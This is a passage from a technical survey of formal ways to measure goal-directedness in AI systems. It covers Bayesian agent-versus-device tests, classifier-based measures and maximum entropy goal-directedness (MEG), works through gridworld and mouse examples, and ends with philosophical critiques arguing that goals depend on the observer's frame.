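Before seeing the record, the observer considers the two families equally likely. By Bayes' rule,

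P(agent | record) = M_agt / (M_agt + M_dev).

A family that could accommodate almost any record has to spread its probability thinly, so it gains little when one of those records occurs.

Real systems make mistakes, and a perfect maximizer would give probability zero to any record that contained one. Orseau and colleagues therefore assume that the system takes one of its best actions with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε. Since the observer doesn't know ε, they average over all values from 0 to 1. Suppose that exactly one action is best at each step, that there are A actions to choose from, and that the system takes the best one in k steps out of T. Then

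P(outputs | inputs, u) = [1 / (A − 1)]^(T − k) × 1 / [(T + 1) × C(T, k)],

where C(T, k) is the number of ways to choose k steps out of T. With four actions and nine best moves out of ten, this is 1/3 × 1/11 × 1/10 = 1/330. Guessing each move at random would give the same record a probability of about one in a million. When several actions are equally good, the formula divides the probability equally among them.

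### Six paths through a gridworld

Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a gridworld with walls and four balloons (red, green, blue and magenta). The system can move up, down, left or right. The agent family contains only four equally weighted utility functions, one for reaching each balloon.

A device sees only what kind of cell lies ahead of it and remembers its last move. There are six kinds of cell and four possible last moves, which makes 24 contexts. A device assigns a move to each context, so there are 4^24, or more than 10^14, deterministic devices. Devices can also make mistakes. If a context comes up n times and the system always makes the same move there, the device family gives those moves a probability of

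6 / [(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3)].

This probability is 1/4 for one visit and 1/84 for six. A system that circles four cells for 24 steps visits four contexts six times each, so its record has a probability of (1/84)^4 under the device family, and the negative natural logarithm of that is 17.7. The table gives the same quantity for each path tested. Lower numbers mean a better fit, and a difference of 1 changes the odds by a factor of about 2.7.

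| Path | Device | Agent | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Turns whenever it faces a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Heads for one balloon, then switches to another | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, with probability 0.92 |

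The third path shows that the method can detect a goal in a clumsy system. The blue balloon is so hard to reach that reaching it, even with detours, favors the agent description by odds of almost 100,000 to 1.

The system that switched balloons looks like an agent only if the agent description allows its goal to change. Orseau and colleagues let the goal change at step t with probability 1/(t + 1), an idea they took from studies of how people interpret one another's movements. Without this assumption, the agent description scores 92.14, and the system looks like a device. The experiment also did not compare the wall-following system's device rule with a goal of avoiding walls, because the agent family contained only balloon goals.

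The posterior probability doesn't show whether either family describes a system well. For the random system, giving each of the four moves a probability of one quarter scores 138.6 over 100 moves, which is better than either family. But because the probabilities of "device" and "agent" must add up to 1, the system still comes out as a device with probability 0.92.

### Every behavior maximizes something

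The experimenters chose those four goals by hand. If an observer may use any utility function at all, the agent family can fit every possible behavior. Take any deterministic policy π and define

U_π = 1 if every output is the one that π prescribes, and 0 otherwise.

Any policy π maximizes a utility function U_π that rewards exactly what π does. A thrown stone maximizes the utility of following its exact parabola, and a wall-follower maximizes the utility of turning at walls. Forbidding utility functions from mentioning actions does not help if they can still refer to the whole history of positions, because one of them will assign 1 to the observed path and 0 to all others. Every system therefore maximizes some utility function, so a good fit is not evidence of a goal unless the candidate utility functions are restricted.

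A constant utility function doesn't cause similar trouble, even though every policy maximizes it. It makes all four moves equally good, so the noise model of Orseau and colleagues gives each a probability of one quarter, and the function predicts no better than guessing. The danger comes from utility functions fitted to the behavior after the fact.

One defense is to penalize complex goals. If ℓ(u) is the length in bits of the shortest description of u, the observer gives u the weight 2^(−ℓ(u)) and weights devices the same way. A device table with 24 entries takes 48 bits, two for each move. A utility function that rewards obeying the table has to contain the table, so it is no shorter and gets no more weight than the device. Naming one of four balloons as the goal takes two bits. Under this rule, the agent description is preferred only if a short goal generates behavior that would take longer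 to list.

Orseau and colleagues found that this defence needs care. Suppose the devices include every computer program, with shorter programs given more weight, as in Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction. Such a program can include a general planner that works out the best actions for any utility function. Any agent can then be rewritten as a device by adding this planner, which has a fixed length, so even a very long record cannot favor the agent description by more than a fixed amount set by that length.

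They therefore suggest a "speed prior" for devices, which also penalizes long computations. But the agent family's planning is still not penalized, so now almost everything may look like an agent. To compensate, they propose a larger penalty for goals, for example 2^(−2ℓ(u)).

They don't derive the factor of two, and the penalty also affects systems that really do have complicated goals. A goal that takes 20 bits to describe would start with about a millionth of the weight it would have without the penalty, so the system might look like a device until the record was long. Description length also depends on the language the observer uses. The gridworld experiments don't show whether the defence works, because they used equal weights on four simple goals.

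MacDermott and colleagues instead let the utility function depend only on chosen variables, such as the states the system reaches, and not on its actions.

### Counting the rewards that a policy serves

Every policy maximizes at least one utility function, so Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, ask how many a given policy maximizes. Suppose a world has two rooms, and at each step the system either stays where it is or crosses to the other room. It has four possible policies: go to the left room and stay, go to the right room and stay, always stay, and always cross. If the reward for being in each room is drawn at random between −1 and 1, the best policy is always to go to the room with the higher reward and stay there. Each of the first two policies is therefore best in half of the draws. The other two are best only if the rewards are exactly equal,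 which practically never happens.

Xu and Rivera define the goal-directedness of a policy π as a ratio:

G(π) = P(π | best policy for a random reward) / P(π | random policy).

In the two-room example, each of the four policies has a one-in-four chance of being picked at random, so the two that head for one room get G = 0.5 / 0.25 = 2 and the other two get 0. All four maximize a constant utility function, but this no longer raises their scores.

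They also consider *sparse* rewards, which are zero almost everywhere. These stand in for simple goals, because one has to specify only a few rewards, and a system must plan several steps ahead to earn them. One version of G compares sparse rewards with random policies, and another compares them with *dense* rewards, which have random values everywhere. Since real systems are never perfectly optimal, Xu and Rivera allow near-optimal policies too.

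In all but tiny worlds, there are too many reward functions to check. They therefore train a classifier on a mixture of policies, half drawn in one way and half in the other, to estimate the probability p that a given policy came from the first source. By Bayes' rule,

G(π) = p / (1 − p),

so a policy that the classifier assigns to the first source with probability 0.8 has G = 4.

This answers the triviality objection in principle, but it has a drawback similar to the simplicity penalty's. G is high for policies that are best for many reward functions, so a system that skilfully pursues one intricate goal can get a low score.

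Xu and Rivera first tested the idea on 10,000 small artificial worlds with ten states and four actions. Every action had a fixed result, and each state had an action that left the system where it was. They computed the best policy for a sparse or dense random reward in half of the worlds and used a random policy in the other half. The clearest difference between the two groups was that the best policies stayed put less often. They also kept more states within reach. The classifiers could not tell policies for sparse rewards from policies for dense ones. In worlds where actions had random effects, 10,000 different rewards produced almost as many different best policies, and the most common one appeared no more than three times, so being the best policy for some reward function hardly distinguished a policy from a random one.

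### What the Taxi classifiers detected

The next test used Taxi, a standard reinforcement-learning task with 500 states and six actions, in which a taxi must pick up a passenger and deliver them to a destination. Xu and Rivera trained 50 programs on sparse random rewards and 50 on dense ones, for 10,000 episodes each. Each program learned a Q-table, which lists the estimated long-run reward of every action in every state, and its policy was to choose the action with the highest estimate. They then trained 40 neural-network classifiers to predict from the policy alone which kind of reward had produced it.

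The classifiers did this well, with a test loss below 0.2, compared with 0.69 for a fifty-fifty guess on the usual logarithmic scale. The two kinds of training therefore leave different traces in the policy, but the difference may not be goal-directedness, so Xu and Rivera also gave the classifiers other kinds of policies.

One set of policies came from training on Taxi's normal reward: +20 for a delivery, −10 for an illegal pickup or drop-off, and −1 for every other step. This reward is fairly sparse, yet the classifiers confidently assigned the policies to the dense group. Xu and Rivera suggest this is because a taxi can collect the delivery reward only once, while policies trained on random sparse rewards could return to collect theirs repeatedly. They had also expected higher ratings for policies that looked ahead using tree search, which people often cite as a model of goal-directed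 computation. These got about the same rating as the ordinary Taxi policies, and the classifiers were less confident about them.

The classifiers did worse on a further test, in which Xu and Rivera changed 70 to 80 actions in each trained policy so that the taxi got stuck in loops. This should have made the policies much less goal-directed and lowered their ratings, but the ratings stayed roughly the same. They also did not change when Xu and Rivera swapped all the actions in pairs, so that each movement became a different one but a policy that stayed put still did so. Xu and Rivera concluded that the classifiers were probably detecting something else, such as how often a policy stays where it is. They question whether the definition of coherence behind this test was a good one, and they describe the Taxi results as inconclusive.

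In their last experiment, Xu and Rivera fine-tuned some copies of the language model LLaMA-2-7B on every token (a word or part of a word) of worked mathematics problems, and others on only one or ten random tokens per text. A classifier trained to detect this difference from the models' internal activity also detected it in copies fine-tuned on another set of problems, and it placed the ten-token copies between the other two groups. But training on fewer tokens is only loosely analogous to pursuing a sparse reward, and Xu and Rivera acknowledge that the classifier may have learned features of the fine-tuning process.

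### Short records and false beliefs

Kenton and colleagues object that Orseau and colleagues' approach cannot work when a system has few options. If a mouse makes a single choice between left and right, its policy already has a very short description, and naming a goal cannot shorten it. They also object that a good fit can be accidental, as with the rock in the pipe.

The formulas of Orseau and colleagues support the first objection. Suppose the cheese is always on the right, and the mouse goes right n times. The device family and the goal of getting the cheese both give this record a probability of 1/(n + 1), so the posterior probability stays at one half, however long the experiment runs.

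The tie breaks if the cheese moves. Suppose the mouse goes to the cheese in ten runs with the cheese on the left and ten with it on the right. A device has to learn a separate response for each side, so the device description gives the record a probability of 1/11 × 1/11 = 1/121. A single goal covers both sides, so the agent description gives it 1/21, and the probability that the mouse is an agent rises to 0.85. This is close to Bennett's unity condition, since the goal's advantage comes from uniting cases that the mechanical description treats separately. The reply is only partial, because the advantage disappears if the devices include the single rule "go toward the cheese".

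The noise model has a different weakness, which is that it treats mistakes as random slips. A novice who loses to a grandmaster is still trying to win, but she errs because she sees that she can take a piece and overlooks the reply. Dennett's strategy allows for this because it predicts what is rational given the system's *beliefs*, which may be incomplete or false. The framework of Orseau and colleagues can in principle represent some of this, since it allows an agent to start with an uncertain model of its environment and learn, but in their experiments they worked out the best moves from the true map.

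This can go badly wrong. Suppose a wasp makes ten moves, the last three of which take it into a sugar-water trap, where it drowns. If it wants to be in the trap, all ten moves were best. If it wants sugar, only the first seven were, because it could have gone on collecting sugar for weeks by staying outside. With four possible moves at each step, the formula favors the first explanation by 27 × 120, or 3,240 to 1, even though nobody believes it.

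The natural fix is to include the wasp's beliefs in the description. If the wasp believes it can leave the trap as easily as it entered, flying in was a good way to get sugar, and "wants sugar" fits all ten moves. But if an observer may attribute any beliefs, the triviality objection returns, since a wasp that hates sugar would also fly into the trap if it believed the trap was empty. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) notes that there are in general many ways to interpret a system as an agent. To limit them, the observer can start from the true map and penalize each departure from it, just as the simplicity prior penalizes long goals. One false belief about exits explains every trapped wasp, while a wasp that hates sugar would need false beliefs about the trap, jam jars and fallen plums. An experimenter could also put an empty trap next to an open dish of sugar water and see where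 the wasps go.

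## The optimality view as a graded score: maximum entropy goal-directedness

The method of Orseau and colleagues can select a description that predicts no better than random guessing. MacDermott and colleagues use random guessing as the baseline. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better one can predict a system's behavior by assuming that it maximizes a certain utility function than by treating all its options as equally likely. MEG is measured in nats, the unit of information based on natural logarithms, and a system that acts at random scores zero.

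A MEG score is always relative to a utility function. For example, a mouse may have a high score for getting cheese and a score of zero for keeping warm.

### What a goal predicts about an imperfect system

To allow for mistakes, MEG uses a separate prediction for each level of success the system could have, whereas Orseau and colleagues assumed random slips.

The running example is simpler than the mouse on ice. A mouse stands in the middle of a small gridworld, with cheese on its left or right with equal probability. It observes where the cheese is and moves toward it or away from it. The utility function U is +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. If the mouse goes to the cheese 80 percent of the time, its expected utility is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6.

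Many policies have an expected utility of 0.6. The mouse might succeed with probability 0.8 on each side, or it might always succeed on the left and succeed with probability 0.6 on the right. The second policy includes a bias to one side that the goal of getting cheese does nothing to explain. To keep such extras out of the prediction, MacDermott's team follows the principle of maximum entropy, which the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed in 1957. Among all the policies that fit the assumptions, one takes the most random. The entropy of a policy π is

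H(π) = −E[log π(action | observation)],

which is higher the harder the actions are to predict. The even-handed policy has an entropy of 0.50 and the biased one has 0.34, so the even-handed policy represents "a mouse that wants cheese and gets it four times out of five".

The calculation has three steps:

1. For every expected utility that some policy could attain, find the most random policy that attains it.
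2. Among these policies, find the one that best predicts what the system actually does, judged by the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the system's choices.
3. Subtract the same quantity for a uniform guess.

If R_U is the set of policies from step 1, the formula is

MEG_U(π) = max_{ρ in R_U} E_π [ Σ_D ( log ρ(D | O_D) − log(1/n_D) ) ].

Here π is the system's real policy, and E_π is the average over what happens when the system follows it. D ranges over the system's decisions, O_D is what the system observes when it makes decision D, and n_D is the number of options it has at D. A tester who has complete records of the system's runs but not its policy can replace E_π with an average over those runs.

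### The mouse, worked through

When there is only one decision, the policies in R_U all have the same form:

ρ(a | s) = exp(β E[U | a, s]) / Σ_a′ exp(β E[U | a′, s]).

The number β is called the rationality parameter. At β = 0, every action is equally likely. As β grows, better actions become more likely, and in the limit the system always takes the best one. A negative β describes a system that prefers worse actions.

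For the mouse, the formula says that it goes to the cheese with probability e^β / (e^β + e^−β). This equals 0.8 when e^(2β) = 4, so β = log 2, or about 0.69. The average log-probability of the mouse's choices is then

0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50.

A uniform guess gets log(1/2) = −0.69, so the score is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19 nats. No other value of β gives a higher score. With β = 1, the model assigns an 88 percent probability to the mouse going to the cheese, and the score drops to 0.17. With β = 2, that probability rises to 98 percent and the score falls to −0.13, which is worse than guessing, because the mouse takes the wrong turn in one run out of five and the model gives that turn only a 2 percent probability.

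If the mouse always goes to the cheese, the best β is infinite. The model then predicts every choice with certainty, and the score is 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69 nats.

MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one. Since 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2, the perfect mouse's behavior in each run is twice as probable if the mouse is seeking the cheese as if it is moving at random. Ten runs give odds of 1,024 to 1. Ten typical runs of the 80 percent mouse, with eight successes and two failures, give odds of about 7 to 1.

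### Rescaling, bounds and influence

A utility function represents preferences, and its unit and zero point are arbitrary. If +1 and −1 describe the mouse's preferences, so do +2 and −2. MacDermott and colleagues prove that replacing U with aU + b, for any nonzero a, does not change MEG.

Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) builds on Brian Ziebart's maximum causal entropy framework, which comes from inverse reinforcement learning, the study of how to infer a reward function from behavior. Researchers often insert their utility function directly into Ziebart's formula, which amounts to fixing β at 1. The result then depends on the scale of the utility function. For the perfect mouse, the log-probability is −0.13 with the original utility function and −0.018 with the doubled one, so the mouse appears more goal-directed even though its goal is the same. In MEG, doubling U halves the best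 β, and the prediction does not change.

MEG is never negative, because R_U always contains the uniform policy, which is the most random policy at its own level of success. The best prediction is therefore at least as good as a uniform guess. The maximum is the sum of log n_D over all decisions, and a system reaches it if it follows a unique optimal policy. A system that follows one of several optimal policies can score lower. For example, if two of four possible moves are tied for best and the system always chooses the same one, the best prediction gives each of the two a probability of one half, so the score is log 4 − log 2 = 0.69 instead of log 4 = 1.39. With a constant utility function, every system scores zero.

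The maximum score grows with the number of decisions, so a score means little unless the maximum is also given. A score of five nats is impossible for the mouse, close to the maximum for a system that makes eight choices between two options, and far below it for a system that makes a hundred such choices.

A third theorem states that a system has a MEG of zero with respect to anything its decisions cannot affect. Even a rooster that crows every morning scores zero with respect to a utility function that rewards sunrise. All its policies get the same expected utility, so R_U contains only the most random one, the uniform policy, which predicts the rooster's behaviour no better than a uniform guess.

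### Reliable failure

Because the factor a may be negative, U and −U give the same score. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese therefore has a MEG of 0.69 with respect to getting cheese, just like the mouse that always gets it.

MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that MEG measures how unlikely a system's performance is to be an accident. Someone who gets all fifty questions wrong on a true-or-false exam almost certainly knows the answers. But MacDermott and colleagues accept that one might prefer to call a system that does worse than random *negatively* goal-directed. In a footnote, they give a signed variant that makes the score negative for such systems by multiplying it by the sign of E_π[U] − E_uniform[U]. They use the unsigned version for simplicity.

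| Chance that the mouse goes to the cheese | Best β | MEG | Signed variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ∞ | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | −0.69 | 0.19 | −0.19 |
| 0 | −∞ | 0.69 | −0.69 |

The signed variant seems closer to what people mean by having a goal, but neither version accounts for false beliefs. A mouse that dislikes cheese and a mouse that craves it but misreads the smell both go to the side without the cheese every time, and they get the same score under either version.

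### When nobody knows the goal

A tester might suspect that a program that recommends videos is trying to change its users' preferences, but not know in which direction. The tester can then choose a set of target variables T and take the highest MEG over all utility functions of T. If T is whether the mouse gets the cheese, the tester needs to check only three functions: one that assigns higher utility to getting it, one that assigns higher utility to not getting it, and one that assigns both the same utility. Every other function is equivalent to one of these after rescaling.

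MacDermott and colleagues answer the objection that every behavior maximizes something by pointing out that the tester can leave the system's own actions out of T. They agree that every deterministic policy gets the maximum score if T contains the actions. For this reason, they say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it writes would not be very insightful.

The restriction excludes some behavior. Suppose a system circles clockwise around four squares on an open floor, and the utility function adds up the values of the squares it visits. From the top left square, the system goes to the top right and not the bottom left, so the top right would have to be the better place to be. From the bottom right, it goes to the bottom left and not the top right, which requires the opposite. As long as the squares' values don't change over time, no such function makes clockwise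 circling the only best policy. The best-fitting function rewards all four squares equally, which predicts each move with probability one half. With four moves available, this gives 0.69 nats per move out of a possible 1.39.

The circling system would still get the maximum if T were its whole path and the function could assign any value to each path. The objection therefore applies whenever the tester allows flexible enough functions. Like the simplicity penalty, MEG depends on someone choosing a limit, in this case on how flexible the functions can be.

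Sometimes T should also include things the system observes. Suppose a robot's instructions name the red balloon half the time and the blue balloon the other half, and the robot always fetches the one named. If T is only the color of the balloon it fetches, the robot seems to have no preference and scores zero. If T also includes the instruction, the function "1 if the colors match" predicts every choice, and the robot scores 0.69.

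### From one decision to many

For longer tasks, MacDermott and colleagues give algorithms for Markov decision processes, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. A single β still covers the whole task, but the tester now has to work out the value of each action from the last step backward:

- At the last step, Q(a) is the expected utility of that step.
- At every earlier step, Q(a) = E[ U + (1/β) log Σ_a′ exp(β Q′(a′)) ], where U is the utility at that step and Q′ contains the values for the next step.
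- The predicted probability of a is proportional to exp(β Q(a)).

The term with the logarithm equals the average value of the next action plus the entropy of that choice divided by β. When β is large, this term is close to the value of the best next action.

The tester then adjusts β step by step. The slope of the predictive accuracy with respect to β is

E_π[U] − E_ρ[U],

the difference between the utility that the real system earns and the utility that the model predicts. If the system earns more than the model, β should rise. For the mouse, the search can start at β = 0, where the model earns 0 and the mouse earns 0.6, and it stops at β = log 2, where both earn 0.6. The accuracy has a single peak as a function of β, so this search cannot get stuck in the wrong place. For a perfect system, β rises forever, but the score still approaches its true value.

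If the utility function is unknown, a neural network can represent it by assigning a number to each state, and the algorithm adjusts the network's weights together with β. The search can get stuck on a lower peak, because the accuracy may have many peaks as a function of the weights. MEG is the maximum score over all utility functions, so the score of the function the search finds is only a lower bound on MEG. In large problems the tester would also have to estimate the values by sampling, which makes even the bound approximate.

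### CliffWorld

MacDermott and colleagues tried both algorithms on CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 gridworld. The system starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right corner without stepping onto the cliff that runs along the top row between them. With probability 0.3, wind pushes it one square further up than its chosen move would take it. The reward is +10 on the goal square, −10 on a cliff square and −1 anywhere else. They computed one score for this reward and another for the best utility function over the squares that a small neural network could find.

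In the first experiment, they varied how well the system played by replacing some of its best actions with random ones.

| Share of random actions | MEG, environment's reward | MEG, unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 20% | 1.5 | 17.4 |
| 30% | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 40% | 0.50 | 6.2 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 90% | 0.008 | 0.09 |

Both scores fall toward zero, as they should, because a system that acts almost at random is not pursuing any utility function over squares. The gap between the columns is more surprising. With 10 percent random actions, the reward the policy was designed for explains less than a tenth as much as the network's function does.

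The paper doesn't discuss this gap, but the noise is a likely cause. MEG models an imperfect system as making mistakes less often when they lose more utility. A system that acts at random 10 percent of the time is as likely to step off a cliff as to waste a move. Suppose it faces two choices, each between a right and a wrong option, and errs 10 percent of the time in both, but a mistake loses 1 unit of utility in one and 10 in the other. If each choice had its own β, the two scores would add up to 0.74. With one β for both, the best total is 0.46, because any β that fits the choice with the larger loss predicts nearly even odds in the other. The neural network can partly avoid this by finding a utility function under which the observed slips lose about the same utility. The random slips fit the noise model of Orseau and colleagues exactly, so their method would probably rate these policies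 as more goal-directed than MEG does.

In the second experiment, the system played optimally, and MacDermott and colleagues made the task easier by enlarging the goal region from one square to four.

| Squares in the goal region | MEG, environment's reward | MEG, unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |

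They report that the score with respect to the reward decreased as the task became easier. It did decrease overall, but it rose from 16.8 to 18.9 at the last step, which they do not explain. They attribute the overall decline to many policies doing well on an easy task, which makes doing well on it weaker evidence of a goal.

The score for the unknown utility stays between 32 and 36 because the optimal policy heads for the nearest goal squares, even when four squares would earn the reward. A utility function that rewards only those nearest squares predicts this behavior better than the real reward does, because the real reward gives no basis for predicting which goal square the system will choose. The utility function that best predicts a system's behavior can therefore be narrower than the one its designers gave it.

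The first row also shows that the network's score is a lower bound on the true maximum. The environment's reward depends only on the square, so it is one of the utility functions over squares, and the true maximum should be at least 37.8. The functions the network found scored only 34.3 on average.

### Limits and later criticism

These experiments ran on a laptop, in an environment with 40 squares. MacDermott and colleagues warn that the calculation may be intractable in high-dimensional settings. Their algorithms also need more than recordings, because the tester must be able to run other policies in the same environment and measure the target variables to find out which levels of success were possible. The researchers hope to apply MEG to utility functions that take a neural network's internal states as input, so that the score would draw on more than behavior.

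A low score can also mean that the tester chose the wrong variables. A mouse that always runs to the warmest corner scores close to zero with respect to cheese if warmth and cheese are unrelated. The score can also depend on whether the tester records the outcome as yes or no or in fine detail.

Because MEG covers only the situations a system actually meets, two nearly identical policies can have very different scores. For example, two robots might follow the same rules in every room of a building, except that one turns left at the front door and the other turns right. If the left wing contains a maze and the right wing an empty hall, their scores may be far apart.

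Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that the definition conflates having a goal with being able to reach it. In a world without cheese, looking for cheese is indistinguishable from wandering, and they infer that any system would count as goal-directed toward whatever it can't influence. They acknowledge that MEG is zero here, but add that zero is then the highest score any behavior can get, so all behaviors are "equally goal-directed". This would be a problem if MEG were a fraction of the maximum, but MEG is an amount of evidence, so a score of zero means there is none.

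They raise a harder case in which a black hole replaces the cheese and the mouse falls in no matter which way it goes. They are unsure whether the theorem about influence applies, since the mouse's moves do change its path. The definition still gives zero, because every policy has the same expected utility, unless the utility function depends on how soon the mouse falls in. They are right that the result depends on how one sets up the model.

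MEG can still confuse a lack of ability with a lack of effort. Suppose a mouse has such a weak sense of smell that it finds the cheese only 80 percent of the time, even when it tries its best. It scores 0.19, the same as a mouse with a perfect sense of smell that finds the cheese equally often because it doesn't always try. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a measure that separates the two by comparing a system's performance with what it could achieve by making full use of its abilities. A score of 1 means that the system makes full use of them, 0 means that it performs no better than random, and a negative score means that it does worse than random. The mouse with the weak sense of smell would score 1. To use this measure, the tester must measure the relevant abilities beforehand and already know which task to score.

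Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, cite MEG but use other scores for their own agent, such as the share of its moves that an optimal policy could also have made. A mouse that always flees the cheese would get the lowest possible score on that measure but the highest on MEG. They also note that consistent failure may come from a lack of ability, which is one reason they examine the model's internal states as well as its behavior.

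Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that MEG assumes a single decision-maker in an environment that doesn't respond to its choice of policy. If two mice compete for a piece of cheese and each takes account of the other, the expected utility of one mouse's policy depends on how its rival would react. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that modeling this mutual influence quickly becomes intractable. A tester could hold the rival's policy fixed and compute the score as before, but the score would then apply only to a mouse facing that rival, and it could change if the rival learned something new.

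## The view that goal-directedness depends on the observer's model

Both families of measures depend on the tester's choices. A MEG score depends on which outcomes the tester records, and the result of Kenton and colleagues' test depends on what the modeler counts as a single run. Some philosophers and AI researchers go further and argue that neither kind of measure detects a property of the system alone. In their view, an observer uses a model to attribute a goal, and an observer with a different model may attribute a different goal or none.

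*A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) starts from this view. It mathematically describes a machine with internal states, along with a set of situations that count as good. The observer supplies this set, which is not a physical feature of the machine. An engineer might take it from a robot's specification, while a biologist might use it to represent a hypothesis about how an organism evolved. Another observer could attribute different norms and beliefs to the same machine.

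### Which cheese, and where the goal is stored

Rajcic and Søgaard defend a strong version of this position, that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Besides the black hole and the competing mice, they raise the problem of how finely to describe a goal. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and it might or might not still go to the cheese if it could eat it only later. Adding a statement to a list that describes a goal makes the goal narrower, and a system that achieves the narrower goal also achieves the wider one.

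The mouse's MEG can depend on what the tester records. Suppose every run has cheddar on one randomly chosen side and brie on the other, and the mouse always goes to the cheddar. If the tester records only whether the mouse gets cheese, the mouse's MEG is zero, because every policy succeeds equally often. If the tester records which cheese the mouse gets, its MEG is 0.69, the maximum. Both scores are correct, because the mouse's choices are excellent evidence that it prefers cheddar to brie but no evidence that it prefers cheese to no cheese.

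If the board contains only cheddar, getting cheese and getting cheddar are the same event, so the two goals have the same score. The tester can separate them by adding brie, much as Kodaj proposed to separate feeding from defecating. Experiments could answer many of the questions that Rajcic and Søgaard ask about the mouse, for example by delaying the meal or splitting the cheese into its ingredients. They are right that the list of possible distinctions never ends, but this doesn't show that the goal depends on the observer. Similarly, a patient's allergy doesn't depend on the doctor, even though a doctor who finds a reaction to peanuts still has to find out whether other legumes cause it.

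Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside the system does not avoid the problem, because two systems can pursue the same goal through very different internal processes. Philosophers call this multiple realizability. To illustrate it, the researchers trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two classification tasks. They then trained a classifier, called a probe, to tell from a network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) which task it had learned. Both a linear and a non-linear probe performed at chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks do not encode goals directly.

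This is weak evidence. They acknowledge that the design of the probes may explain the result, although they doubt it. Raw weights are also hard to interpret, because reordering the units in a hidden layer changes the list of weights but not what the network does. Xu and Rivera, whom they criticize, used a language model's internal activity, not its weights. Sorting points into two classes is also a weak example of having a goal.

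Rajcic and Søgaard's other argument about internal states is harder to answer. A mouse may learn to search for cheese while its brain registers only that it is looking for something yellow. An experimenter can test which feature guides the mouse by putting down a yellow sponge. But where cheese is the only yellow thing around, the experiment does not settle whether to describe the mouse as seeking cheese or as seeking yellow things. Someone explaining how the mouse acquired the habit will probably choose cheese, while someone predicting what it will do in a room full of yellow sponges will choose yellow. Rajcic and Søgaard infer that the environment partly defines a goal, so a complete record of the mouse's brain could still fail to determine its goal.

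They conclude that a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system. They accept that the measures may be useful tools if researchers state their assumptions and apply the measures in suitable settings. But they object that researchers borrow Dennett's intentional stance, on which several descriptions can be equally good if each predicts well, and then treat the resulting score as the amount of some hidden property.

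### Four conditions for agency

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, reach a similar conclusion about agency as a whole. They start from the 2009 account by Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues, in which a system is an agent if it has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has goals or norms, and adapts its behavior in light of them. Abel and colleagues argue that an observer must make a choice before checking each condition, and they call the four choices together a reference frame.

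- **Boundary.** The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which may count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on the activity. With a program that uses a neural network, one could draw the boundary around the whole network or only its last few layers, and the optimal policy can depend on which.
- **Source of action.** A wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it is not the source of its fall, whereas a bird is the source of its wingbeats. To make this difference precise, Abel and colleagues turn to the method of Kenton and colleagues, whose results depend on the variables in the causal model.
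- **Goals.** Every system with outputs behaves as if it had some goal. A broken thermostat that always gives the same setting could have the goal of giving that setting, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. The observer needs a principle to exclude such goals.
- **Adaptation.** A policy that always gives the same response to the same input changes its output when the input changes, but it is also a single rule that never changes. Whether it adapts depends on which changes count.

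Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary. They present a philosophical argument rather than a proof, give no formal definition of a frame, and leave open how to choose one.

The word "arbitrary" fits some of the four conditions better than others. A person and a person with a stick are different things, so it is no surprise if questions about them have different answers. Abel and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that their case does not rest on the boundary alone. Adaptation also seems less arbitrary than they suggest. They quote the engineer Lotfi Zadeh, who wrote in 1963 that what matters is what a system is adaptive to. The sensor robot adapts to the position of the box but not to crossed wires, so an observer who calls it "adaptive" because of the first does not contradict one who denies it because of the second.

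The argument about goals is stronger, although one part of it, that a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any behavior, is not a problem for the optimality measures. The rock's goal of seeming to be a rock is a utility function fitted to its behavior, and an observer can exclude such functions only by limiting which ones are allowed. Abel and colleagues also note that behavior leaves the reward undetermined "without intervention", which suggests that experiments can narrow the possible rewards.

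*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026), which draws on the same account from 2009, objects that an infinite regress follows if an outside agent must draw the line between a system and its surroundings, presumably because the outside agent also needs another agent to draw its boundary. This is a problem for the view that nothing is an agent until somebody draws its boundary. It is less of a problem for Abel and colleagues, whose main claim is about measuring agency. A boundary can be a description that fits the system whether or not anyone has written it down.

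### What the two families concede

Kenton and colleagues accept that what counts as a decision or a utility is "frame-dependent", and they illustrate this with three modelers who study the same thermometer. A designer draws a blueprint, somebody builds a thermometer from it, and the thermometer's readings are either correct or not.

| Variables in the model | Decision | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness | Blueprint | Correctness |
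| Thermometer, correctness | Thermometer | Correctness |
| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

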